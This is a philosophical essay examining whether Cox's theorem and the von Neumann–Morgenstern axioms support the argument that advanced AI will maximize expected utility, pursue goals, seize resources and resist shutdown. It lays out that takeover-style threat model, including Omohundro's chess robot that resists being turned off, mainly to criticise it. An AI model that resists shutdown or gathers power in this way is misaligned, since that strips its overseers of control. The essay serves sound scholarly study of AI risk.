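# From probabilistic belief to expected-utility agency: the missing step in AI risk arguments

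## Belief, preference and the argument from ideal reasoning to dangerous AI

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. In this literature, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. According to the orthodox doctrine, expected-utility theory, an agent that is unsure what its options will lead to should prefer the one with the highest expected value by its own standards. Philosophers, mathematicians and economists developed the theory with human choices in mind. Since about 2007, some writers on AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, have also used it to forecast how machines more capable than any person would behave.

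The argument from ideal reasoning to dangerous AI combines several different kinds of claims, and its conclusion does not follow from the laws of rational thought alone. The claims are that a perfect reasoner would handle uncertainty with probabilities, that a perfect agent would maximize expected utility, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would come close to being such an agent and would therefore pursue goals, gather power and resist shutdown. The mathematics behind the first claim concerns belief and leaves open what the reasoner wants.

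### Beliefs, preferences and a rule for choosing

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain thinks rain is unlikely but far from impossible. Credences are probabilistic when they obey the laws of probability, which here require the same person to have a credence of 0.7 in no rain. To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. To decide what to do, an agent also needs a rule that leads from its beliefs and preferences to an act.

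Expected-utility theory supplies one such rule. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it through money. A bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of £3, because half of 10 minus half of 4 is 3. The theory keeps this averaging but changes what goes into it. Money is not all that people care about, so utilities take the place of pounds: a utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how desirable the agent finds it. And since people seldom know the objective chances, the agent's own credences take their place. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. In symbols, for an act *a* and the possible states of the world *s*,

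EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

where Cr(*s*) is the credence in a state, U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all the states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Only two states matter, rain and no rain. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.3 in rain and the following utilities, chosen here for easy arithmetic.

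| | Rain (0.3) | No rain (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 6 | dry but encumbered: 6 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 7 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of (0.3 × 0) + (0.7 × 10) = 7. Taking it has a utility of 6 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 6. A walker who maximizes expected utility therefore leaves it at home, and would do so at any credence in rain below 0.4.

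Suppose the walker has two companions who have read the same forecast and share the same credence of 0.3. The first hardly notices the weight of an umbrella and assigns carrying it a utility of 8, so this companion takes it. The second agrees with the walker about every utility in the table but follows a more cautious rule, picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome has a utility of 6 with the umbrella and 0 without it, so this companion takes the umbrella too. All three could have flawless probabilistic beliefs, yet both companions act differently from the walker, one because of a preference and the other because of a choice rule. Any argument that starts from ideal belief and ends with a particular kind of behavior therefore has to specify both the agent's preferences and its choice rule.

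Utilities can't be observed directly, so decision theorists usually define them using lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose a soaking has a utility of 0 and a free dry walk has a utility of 10. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 6 if the walker would be indifferent between carrying it for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the free dry walk and a 40% chance of the soaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and, later, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

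The utility scale is arbitrary, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Doubling every utility or adding 50 to each would not change any of the walker's choices. The numbers also can't be compared between people, since two walkers with identical tables may differ enormously in how much they mind getting wet. The method assumes that the walker already ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Representation theorems justify this assumption by showing that preferences can always be described this way if they satisfy certain axioms.

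### Calculating and acting as if

The claim that an agent maximizes expected utility can be read in two ways. On the stronger reading, the agent contains a credence function and a utility function, calculates the expected utility of each available act and chooses the act with the highest. On the weaker reading, the agent only has to make the choices that such a calculation would pick, whatever goes on inside it. Bales adopts the weaker reading for AI, reasoning that we can predict a system's behavior without a theory of its internal structure.

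A human case shows the difference clearly. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a hospital administrator named Robert who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with none in between. An observer could equally well describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. Robert may have no figure in mind, and may find the idea of one offensive.

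As-if descriptions are inferred from a pattern of choices, and more than one may fit the same pattern. An observer who fits a utility function to a machine's past behavior learns less than an engineer who finds an explicit utility function inside the machine, because the engineer learns what the machine is computing. How much less the observer learns matters a great deal for the argument about AI.

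The word "preference" is similarly ambiguous. Many economists use it to mean a disposition to choose, so an agent prefers tea to coffee if it would take tea when offered both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. Writers on AI often favor the economists' usage because it lets them avoid deciding whether a machine judges anything. But preferences defined this way are not separate from behavior, so they cannot do much to explain it.

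### The argument in five claims

Set out in full, the argument from ideal reasoning to dangerous AI runs as follows.

1. An ideal reasoner has probabilistic beliefs.
2. An ideal agent maximizes expected utility.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will approximate an ideal agent.
4. An agent that maximizes expected utility is goal-directed.
5. Goal-directed agents seek power and resist shutdown.

To conclude that AI is dangerous to people, the argument also needs a mismatch between the AI's goals and human ones. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that very competent systems would be better than people at achieving their aims, which is a serious risk to the extent that those aims differ from people's.

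The best-known mathematical support for the claim about belief is Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from conditions on how degrees of belief should relate to one another. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that preferences play no part in the theorem. The umbrella case shows why this matters. Ideal belief can supply the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility, but not the utilities themselves or a reason to average them instead of guarding against the worst outcome.

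Most writers who make the step to expected utility rely on a separate argument, known as a coherence argument, that advanced agents will maximize expected utility because otherwise they would pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person would pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more again to swap the pear for an apple. They would end up where they started but with less money, and would have done better to refuse every trade.

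Bales reconstructs the usual argument that an advanced AI would come close to ideal reasoning. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, more competent systems will outlast the others, and AI will help to build better AI. If a tendency to accept sure losses makes a system less competent, these pressures should reduce that tendency. Bales doubts that they would eliminate it entirely, because consistency has drawbacks too. An agent that tried to weigh every fine-grained possibility would face an intractable computation.

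"Goal-directed" is the least precise term in the argument. It roughly means acting to bring about particular future states of the world across varied circumstances. A commuter who finds the usual road closed and takes another is goal-directed about getting to work. Grace contrasts goal-directed behavior with that of a creature that twitches on the ground regardless of the consequences, and of one that always takes whichever option is labeled "A". The term has no agreed formal definition, and most of the literature relies on examples like these.

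Whether an agent that maximizes expected utility is goal-directed depends on its utility function. By definition, a utility function can rank future states of the world, but it can also rank entire histories, meaning full sequences of observations and actions. An agent with a utility function over histories might score highly just by making the right movement at each moment, without aiming at any result.

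The claim about power and shutdown rests on a simpler thought, that resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal.

Critics have questioned every part of the argument, but the dispute centers on two steps. The first goes from probabilistic belief to maximizing expected utility, which shifts the subject from what an agent believes to what it prefers and how it chooses. The second goes from maximizing expected utility to being goal-directed, which shifts the subject from a formal description of choices to a prediction about what the agent will try to do to the world.

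### Who has argued in this way

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), he proposed that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the kind of rational agent found in von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a later conference paper (Omohundro 2008), he turned this into a list of "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

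Omohundro presented the same ideas more briefly in a ten-minute lecture in March 2008, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He asked the audience to imagine a robot built to play chess. He argued that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is vulnerable to losing resources for nothing. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, but a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove all of them, if doing so did not take too many resources. The robot would therefore become something like the rational agent of economics textbooks. It would resist being turned off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would try to acquire more space, energy and matter.

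In this version, Omohundro first defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, then argues that it will become a consistent maximizer. He therefore assumes goals of the relevant kind, and gives no reason in the lecture to think that a maximizer must have them. The assumption is reasonable enough for a chess robot, but less obviously so for every advanced AI.

Yudkowsky is a leading popularizer of the case for expected utility, and in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* he calls probability and expected utility "a package deal". He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. He also says that his worked examples only argue intuitively that a theorem should exist, and he leaves the proofs to others. He concludes that, for now, the obvious answer is that an advanced AI would look at least approximately like an expected-utility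 maximizer to people who can't catch it making incoherent choices. Bales draws partly on Yudkowsky in setting out the argument he criticizes, but warns that Yudkowsky's own views are subtler.

Few authors assert all five claims as a proof. Thornley finds that writers typically argue first that agents will maximize expected utility, then suggest that such agents are likely to seem goal-directed, seek power and resist shutdown. The five-claim version is a composite that makes it easier to check how each claim leads to the next.

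Researchers disagree about how much of this argument is sound. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argue that an agent that does not maximize expected utility will give up things it values for nothing, so capable AI should come to resemble a maximizer. Thornley answers that no theorem establishes this, and that an agent can avoid dominated strategies while leaving some pairs of options unranked. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behavior maximizes some utility function, so calling an AI a maximizer implies nothing about its goals. Grace, who sets out Shah's case in order to rebut it, accepts the logical point but thinks that pressure toward coherence still makes goal-directed behavior more likely. Others put less weight on the theorems and expect goal-directed AI mainly because developers train and select their systems to get results.

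## What Cox's theorem proves about belief and why it leaves preference open

The physicist Richard Cox published his theorem in 1946. He listed a few conditions that any sensible way of judging how believable claims are should meet, and showed that every system meeting them is equivalent to probability theory, though possibly on a different scale.

Cox's theorem mattered because of an old dispute in statistics. On the orthodox view, as Van Horn explains in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (2003), a probability is a long-run frequency of repeatable events. This leaves it unclear why the rules for frequencies should also govern a person's confidence in a one-off event, such as rain this afternoon. The theorem gives a reason that does not involve frequencies.

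### The premises

A plausibility is a real number measuring how believable a proposition is given some information. (A | X) denotes the plausibility of proposition A given information X, and (B | A, X) denotes the plausibility of B given both A and X. At the outset, a higher number means only "more believable". The scale need not run from 0 to 1, and the plausibilities of rain and no rain need not add up to any particular total. Van Horn's version has the following main premises.

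- Every plausibility is a single real number, with a top value for propositions known to be true.
- Logically equivalent propositions have the same plausibility, and a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" has the top value.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A: (not A | X) = S(A | X). The function S never rises as its input rises, so growing more confident of rain can't make anyone more confident of no rain.
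- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A: (A and B | X) = F((A | X), (B | A, X)). The function F is continuous and strictly increasing in both inputs.

The premise about "and" needs some defense, since F could have taken other inputs. Van Horn takes his rationale from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. For "it rains and the path floods" to be true, it has to rain, and given that it rains, the path has to flood. If it stays dry, the whole statement is false whatever one thinks about flooding.

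The plausibility of "A and B" can't be determined from the separate plausibilities of A and B alone. Heads and tails are equally plausible for a fair coin, so a rule that used only those plausibilities would have to give "heads and heads" the same plausibility as "heads and tails", although the first is as likely as heads and the second is impossible. Van Horn rules out several other candidate rules in the same way and finds that four remain. He admits that he has no fully compelling reason to choose among them, and picks the simplest.

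### From "and" to multiplication

The proof relies mainly on the fact that the grouping of propositions joined by "and" makes no difference. Take three propositions: it rains (A), the path floods (B) and the walker arrives late (C). Let *x* be the plausibility of A, *y* the plausibility of B given A, and *z* the plausibility of C given both A and B.

A reasoner can first combine rain with flooding, which gives F(*x*, *y*), and then bring in lateness, which gives F(F(*x*, *y*), *z*). Or the reasoner can first combine flooding with lateness, on the supposition that it rains, which gives F(*y*, *z*), and then bring in rain, which gives F(*x*, F(*y*, *z*)). Both calculations concern the same proposition, so they must agree:

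F(F(*x*, *y*), *z*) = F(*x*, F(*y*, *z*)).

This equation, known as the associativity equation, eliminates many rules that look harmless, such as combining plausibilities by averaging them. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging the first two gives 0.4, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.6. Averaging the last two gives 0.7, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.45, so the same proposition gets two different plausibilities.

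Both multiplication and addition pass the test. A reasoner could give certainty a plausibility of 0, a coin landing heads once −1, two heads in a row −2 and three −3. This reasoner handles "and" by adding. Raising 2 to the power of each number converts these plausibilities to probabilities, so −1, −2 and −3 become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and addition becomes multiplication.

The mathematician János Aczél proved that every solution is of this kind. If F is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, there is a rescaling *g* that turns it into addition, so that *g*(F(*x*, *y*)) = *g*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). Since exponentials turn sums into products, the rescaling *w*(*x*) = exp(*g*(*x*)) turns F into multiplication:

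*w*(A and B | X) = *w*(A | X) × *w*(B | A, X).

This is the product rule of probability theory. It also determines the values for certainty and impossibility. Adding a tautology to a proposition doesn't change its plausibility, so multiplying by the value for certainty must have no effect, and that value must be 1. The value for impossibility must be 0. If it were higher, say 0.1, the conjunction of two propositions with values of 0.2 could have a value of 0.04, making it less plausible than an impossibility.

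### From "not" to the sum rule

The remaining step is to find S, the function that gives the plausibility of a proposition's denial from that of the proposition. Denying a proposition twice restores it, so S(S(*x*)) = *x*. S also decreases continuously from the top of the scale to the bottom, so there is exactly one value at which a proposition and its denial are equally plausible. In probability theory that value is 1/2. It may be different on the scale *w*, but raising every value to a suitable power moves it to 1/2 and preserves the product rule.

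Suppose a reasoner gives rain a plausibility of 0.6 and no rain a plausibility of 0.8, multiplies plausibilities for "and", and always takes *x* to √(1 − *x*²) for "not". The two plausibilities add up to 1.4, but their squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. The reasoner's plausibilities are the square roots of probabilities.

Once the balance point is at 1/2, a second equation determines S completely. Let *y* be the rescaled plausibility of rain and *x* that of rain and flooding together. There are two ways to calculate the value for rain without flooding. One starts from rain. By the product rule, flooding given rain has the value *x*/*y*, so no flooding given rain has the value S(*x*/*y*), and multiplying by *y* gives the answer. The other starts from "not both rain and flooding", which has the value S(*x*). If that is true, either there is no rain or there is rain without flooding. No rain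 has the value S(*y*) overall, so within this case it has the value S(*y*)/S(*x*), and rain without flooding has whatever S makes of that. Setting the two answers equal gives

*y* × S(*x*/*y*) = S(*x*) × S(S(*y*)/S(*x*)).

S(*x*) = 1 − *x* is the only function that satisfies this equation and the other conditions. If the probability of rain is 0.3 and the probability of rain and flooding is 0.15, both calculations give 0.15. Because S(*x*) = 1 − *x*, the plausibilities of a proposition and its denial add up to 1 after rescaling, which is the sum rule.

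The two rules yield the rest of elementary probability theory, including Bayes's rule for learning from evidence. The rescaling is reversible and preserves order, so it loses no information. If no rescaling can turn someone's reasoning into probability, that reasoning violates at least one premise.

The theorem constrains how a person's credences relate to one another but leaves the credences themselves almost entirely open. Two walkers can read the same forecast and have credences of 0.3 and 0.9 in rain, and both can satisfy every premise as long as each walker's other credences are consistent with it.

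### Which premises are in dispute

Critics have objected most to measuring plausibility with a single number. Doing so implies that, for any two propositions, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. Some rival theories use a pair of numbers instead, so that a person can have little belief in either a proposition or its denial.

Glenn Shafer, who developed one of these theories, gives the example of life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it and divides belief equally between "life" and "no life" gives life a probability of 1/2. Dividing belief equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" gives life a probability of only 1/3. Van Horn replies that the longer list includes the information that life needs a planet, so the two answers rest on different information and don't conflict. He concedes that Bayesians, who treat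 probabilities as degrees of belief, haven't agreed on how to represent ignorance.

Van Horn also gives a practical defense of representing a degree of belief with a single number. He writes that this is the simplest option, and that theories with two numbers lack the simple decision rule of maximizing expected utility. This is a reasonable consideration, but it doesn't help derive expected utility from Cox's theorem, because it uses the convenience of expected utility as a reason to accept a premise about belief. An argument can't use a principle to motivate its premises and then present that principle as a discovery that follows from them.

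The theorem also requires F to be strictly increasing. If F only has to be non-decreasing, the rule "take the smaller of the two plausibilities" satisfies the remaining requirements, and no rescaling turns it into multiplication. The proof also requires enough different plausibilities to leave no gaps in the scale. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite counterexample that shows the theorem can fail without this condition. The associativity equation follows only for values that some propositions actually have, and a small finite problem may have too few of them to determine F.

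Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, considers several sets of assumptions that would repair the proof and finds them all rather strong and arguably unnatural. Van Horn answers that a logic of plausible reasoning should cover every problem, as ordinary logic does. Even a single proposition can have infinitely many plausibilities as the background information varies. For example, the plausibility that a radioactive atom will decay within the hour depends on its half-life, which could be any value in a continuous range.

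Van Horn later found a derivation that avoids the problem. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) drops the density condition, the functions F and S as premises, and the assumption that all plausibilities are comparable, and still shows that plausibilities match probabilities. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, the post that announced the result, lists the replacements. One is that irrelevant information makes no difference to a plausibility. Another is that if A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B. A commenter called the second condition strong because it gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. Van Horn answered that a reasoner whose information does not rule out a world has no basis for giving it probability zero.

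The newer theorem supports the claim about belief more strongly, at least for readers who accept its premises. Like the older premises, these are only about plausibilities.

### Four agents with one forecast

An agent can be described by its plausibilities and a choice rule, which maps those plausibilities and a list of available acts to one act or none. Every premise of Cox's theorem is a condition on the plausibilities alone, so changing the choice rule doesn't affect whether the premises hold. The theorem therefore implies nothing about an agent's choices except what holds under every possible choice rule.

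Suppose four agents share the walker's credence of 0.3 in rain and the walker's utilities: 6 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for a soaking and 10 for a dry walk without the umbrella. A maximizer picks the act with the highest expected utility, a minimizer picks the act with the lowest, and a worst-case chooser follows the cautious companion's rule. A forecaster reports its credences but doesn't act.

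Suppose a dark cloud then appears, and all four agents believe such clouds appear on 70% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. By Bayes's rule, their credence in rain becomes (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella falls to 5, while that of taking it stays at 6.

| Agent | Before the cloud (credence 0.3) | After the cloud (credence 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
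| Maximizer | leaves the umbrella | takes it |
| Minimizer | takes the umbrella | leaves it |
| Worst-case chooser | takes the umbrella | takes it |
| Forecaster | reports 0.3 | reports 0.5 |

The four agents agree about the weather at both times and learn from the cloud in the same way, so an examiner who looked only at their beliefs could not tell them apart. But the maximizer and the minimizer do opposite things, the worst-case chooser ignores the cloud when choosing, and the forecaster does nothing with what it learned.

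An observer who defines preference by choice could describe the minimizer as a maximizer with reversed utilities, and would conclude that it likes getting wet. The worst-case chooser is harder to redescribe as a maximizer. Any maximizer that prefers a dry walk without an umbrella to carrying one, and carrying one to getting soaked, will leave the umbrella at home once its credence in rain is low enough. With the utilities used here, that happens below 0.4. Other utilities would move the threshold but not remove it. The worst-case chooser ranks the three outcomes the same way but has no threshold: it takes the umbrella even at a credence of one in a billion, and leaves it only when rain is impossible. No utilities for those outcomes can reproduce this behavior.

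Carrying an umbrella because of a one-in-a-billion chance of rain may be foolish, but the person's beliefs are not at fault. Showing that the choice is irrational would require a principle about choice.

Beliefs about value do not supply the missing principle. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in the proposition "I ought to take the umbrella". Cox's theorem then requires, by the sum rule, a credence of 0.1 in its denial. But the theorem does not determine whether the first credence should be 0.9, and it does not make the reasoner act on it. People often fail to do what they are almost sure they ought to do, and this need not violate the sum rule.

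### Jaynes on inference and decision

The theorem's best-known champion was Jaynes, who calls the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" in *Probability Theory* (1996). He means inference of any kind, whether or not chance is involved. He describes his topic as the best way to process incomplete information, which does not include drawing conclusions about what to do.

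Jaynes takes up choice separately, in the chapter *Decision theory, historical background* (2003). Earlier in the book, an imaginary robot tests a batch of items and updates its probabilities as the results come in, until it has to accept the batch, reject it or order another test. Jaynes writes that "nothing in probability theory per se" could settle the critical levels at which the robot changes its decision. He says those levels obviously also depend on value judgments, including judgments about the consequences of a wrong decision and the cost of further tests.

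An invented example shows how much those judgments can affect the robot's decision. Suppose the robot has finished testing, with a credence of 0.1 that the batch is bad. Scrapping a good batch would waste £20, and shipping a bad one would cost £100 in refunds. The expected loss is £10 from shipping and £18 from scrapping, so a robot that minimizes expected loss ships the batch. If the items are brake parts and shipping a bad batch would cost £1,000, the expected loss from shipping rises to £100 and the same robot scraps the batch. The credence above which it scraps has dropped from about 0.17 to about 0.02, but its credence that the batch is bad is still 0.1.

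Jaynes remarks that the solution to the decision problem seemed so immediate and intuitive that he had felt no need for a formal theory until that point in the book. Many readers will share the intuition. But the rule for choosing is an addition to Cox's theorem, and its appearance in the same book is no reason to trust it as much as the theorem.

### How rationalist writers use the theorem

Cox's theorem has found an unusual later audience among the rationalists, an online community that grew up partly around Yudkowsky's writing and is strongly interested in both good reasoning and AI. Much of their use of the theorem stays within its limits. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* describes strong Bayesianism, the position that probability theory is the only workable extension of logic to degrees of certainty. The paper invokes Cox to address what researchers can conclude from their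 data, and how confidently, which it calls an epistemic question.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* links Cox's theorem much more closely to choice. At the end, Yudkowsky names two of the coherence theorems behind his informal examples: Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem, a result about decision rules by the statistician Abraham Wald. He then writes that expected utility is the only structure with such a large family of theorems behind it. A reader could easily conclude that Cox proved something about expected utility.

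Yudkowsky's wording suggests that he meant Cox's theorem to support only the use of probabilities, and relied on other results for the rest of the case for expected utility. His summary of Cox concerns only states of knowledge, which correspond to probabilities if learning A and then B leaves a reasoner in the same state as learning B and then A, and some other assumptions hold. When he asks why anyone should multiply utilities by probabilities, he cites Wald.

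On that reading, Yudkowsky has not misstated the theorem, but he has made the case for expected utility look better supported than it is, because a result about belief alone shouldn't count as an independent argument for expected utility. The results he needs can reach conclusions about choice because they start from premises about it. In his account, an agent that avoids dominated strategies must weight its utilities by numbers that behave like probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage had likewise derived probabilities from preferences.

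### Can a bounded mind meet the premises?

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel challenged the theorem's relevance on different grounds, in a published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded. Goertzel admired the mathematics but denied that it applied to real minds. He said that one of Cox's assumptions is roughly that different routes to the same conclusion must produce the same estimate, and argued that only a mind with unlimited computing power could guarantee this.

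A limited reasoner cannot reliably satisfy the premise that equivalent propositions have equal plausibility. A person may give a claim 60% in one wording and 80% in another without noticing that the two wordings are equivalent. The textbook way to check is to write out a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false. With 30 basic propositions, the table has more than a billion rows. Faster methods exist, but any limited reasoner will eventually meet statements too complicated to compare in the time it has.

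Muehlhauser replied that nobody has infinite computing power and that probability theory is an ideal that finite beings can approximate. He thought science had outdone faith and tradition because it came closer to that ideal. Goertzel's own AI design made heavy use of probability, but he answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason with very limited resources. He therefore considered it an act of faith to assume that the best way is to apply the rules of probability explicitly.

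Each of them has a point. Cox's theorem describes systems that meet all its premises and doesn't rank those that fall short. Consistency alone is also a poor measure of how good a bounded reasoner is. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain every day obeys the sum rule and is nearly useless. One who studies the clouds and announces a 31% chance of rain and a 68% chance of no rain breaks the rule but may be well worth listening to. The second forecaster can still use the ideal to find a mistake. The two figures should add up to 100%, so at least one of them needs correcting, though the rule can't determine which.

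More computing power would ease Goertzel's worry about consistency, but it would not supply a preference or a choice rule, and neither he nor Muehlhauser claimed that it would. Muehlhauser listed probability theory and decision theory as separate parts of his ideal of rationality. When he asked how Goertzel would program an AI to build the most accurate possible model of reality, Goertzel doubted that this was the best goal for AI development, because an accurate model does nothing helpful by itself.

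## The further axioms that yield expected utility: von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage

The principles about choice that Cox's theorem lacks came largely from economics. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries and showed that any agent meeting them ranks lotteries by expected utility. Ten years later, Leonard Savage published a similar theorem for agents that start with no probabilities.

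### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Let *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z stand for a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. X and Z may be final outcomes or lotteries themselves. The agent must have preferences over all the lotteries that a finite list of outcomes allows. It must also treat a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances, so that a half chance of a half chance of a prize is worth exactly as much as a quarter chance. The axioms are:

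- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, there is some probability *p* at which it is indifferent between Y and *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z.
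- Independence: for any Z and any probability *p* above 0 and below 1, the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when it finds *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z at least as good as *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

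Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with even one such gap in its preferences, however orderly the rest are. Transitivity has critics too, since someone might compare one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty, and end up with circular rankings.

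Continuity implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is small enough. Many people who insist they would never risk their lives for $10 would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

A coin toss illustrates the case for independence. Suppose an agent will receive Z if the coin lands tails, whatever it chooses, and has to decide whether to receive X or Y if it lands heads. The choice makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, so the agent should choose as it would between X and Y alone. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on this axiom without stating it. Jacob Marschak and Paul Samuelson seem to have been the first to write it down, in the early 1950s. It is also the axiom people most famously break, in a pair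 of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais.

The axioms exclude two of the four agents that share a forecast: the forecaster, which has no preferences, and the worst-case chooser. The maximizer satisfies all the axioms, and so does the minimizer if its choices define its preferences. The worst-case chooser violates continuity because it takes the umbrella whenever a soaking is possible, so no probability makes a gamble between the dry walk and the soaking exactly as good as the umbrella. It also violates independence because it prefers the dry walk to the umbrella but is indifferent between them when each is combined with the same chance of a soaking.

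### How the axioms produce a utility function

The walker's three outcomes illustrate the proof. Let A be walking dry without the umbrella, B carrying the umbrella, and C getting soaked. A is the best outcome and has a utility of 1, and C is the worst and has a utility of 0.

Completeness and transitivity imply that the three outcomes can be ranked. Continuity implies that some lottery between A and C is as good as B. For this walker, as before, that lottery gives a 0.6 chance of A, so u(B) = 0.6.

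Now suppose the walker has to choose between two lotteries that it has never considered:

- L: a 0.2 chance of A and a 0.8 chance of B
- M: a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C

The lottery 0.6A + 0.4C is as good as B, so independence allows the walker to replace B with that lottery inside L. L is therefore as good as a 0.2 chance of A and a 0.8 chance of the lottery. In total, A has a probability of 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68, and C has the remaining 0.32.

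The comparison is now between a 0.68 chance of the best outcome and a 0.70 chance of it, with the worst outcome otherwise. Preferring the higher chance also depends on independence, though it may look too obvious to need an axiom. The two lotteries share a 0.68 chance of A and a 0.30 chance of C, and the remaining 0.02 goes to A in one and to C in the other. Since the walker prefers A to C, independence requires it to prefer the lottery in which the 0.02 goes to A. By transitivity, the walker prefers M to the original L.

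L's expected utility is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.68 and M's is 0.70, the same two numbers as before.

The general proof repeats these moves for any finite list of outcomes. Continuity matches each outcome with a lottery between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. Only one chance will do, because a higher chance of the best is always better. Independence then permits swapping every outcome for its matching lottery. After the swaps, each lottery has become a simple gamble between the best and the worst, in which the total chance of the best is

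*p*₁u(O₁) + *p*₂u(O₂) + … + *p*ₙu(Oₙ),

where *p*₁ is the probability of the outcome O₁, and so on. This sum is the expected utility. In the other direction, an agent that ranks lotteries by an average of this kind automatically satisfies all four axioms.

The averaging comes from independence, which forbids the agent to care about how the possible outcomes of a single lottery combine. This rules out an agent that would give up some expected utility for a better worst case. The theorem applies equally to an agent that will choose only once, because it doesn't rely on the common defense of averaging, that someone who takes thousands of small gambles will end up close to the average.

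### The missing bridge from credence to choice

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem deals with lotteries whose probabilities are given, as in a raffle where the number of tickets is public. In most decisions, the probabilities are not given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but still has to judge whether they apply to the day of the climb. The philosopher Johanna Thoma observes that the theorem is compatible with any interpretation of probability, including degrees of belief, provided the probabilities are already available.

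Cox's theorem can supply the probabilities that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs, but only with the further premise that the agent's plausibilities, once rescaled into probabilities, are the weights that govern its choices. If the walker has a credence of 0.3 in rain, for example, it must value "£100 if it rains" exactly as much as a raffle ticket with a 0.3 chance of £100. Given this premise, an ideal reasoner's credences turn each act into a lottery, and the four axioms then yield expected utility.

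A definition can hide the bridge. In Bales's definition, the options an agent ranks are probability distributions over outcomes, and the probabilities represent the agent's credences. A bet on rain and a raffle ticket with the same odds and prize are then the same option, so the agent can't prefer either to the other. Bales acknowledges in a note that speaking of an AI system's credences at all is a substantial assumption.

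The best-known challenge to the step from probabilistic belief to expected utility comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

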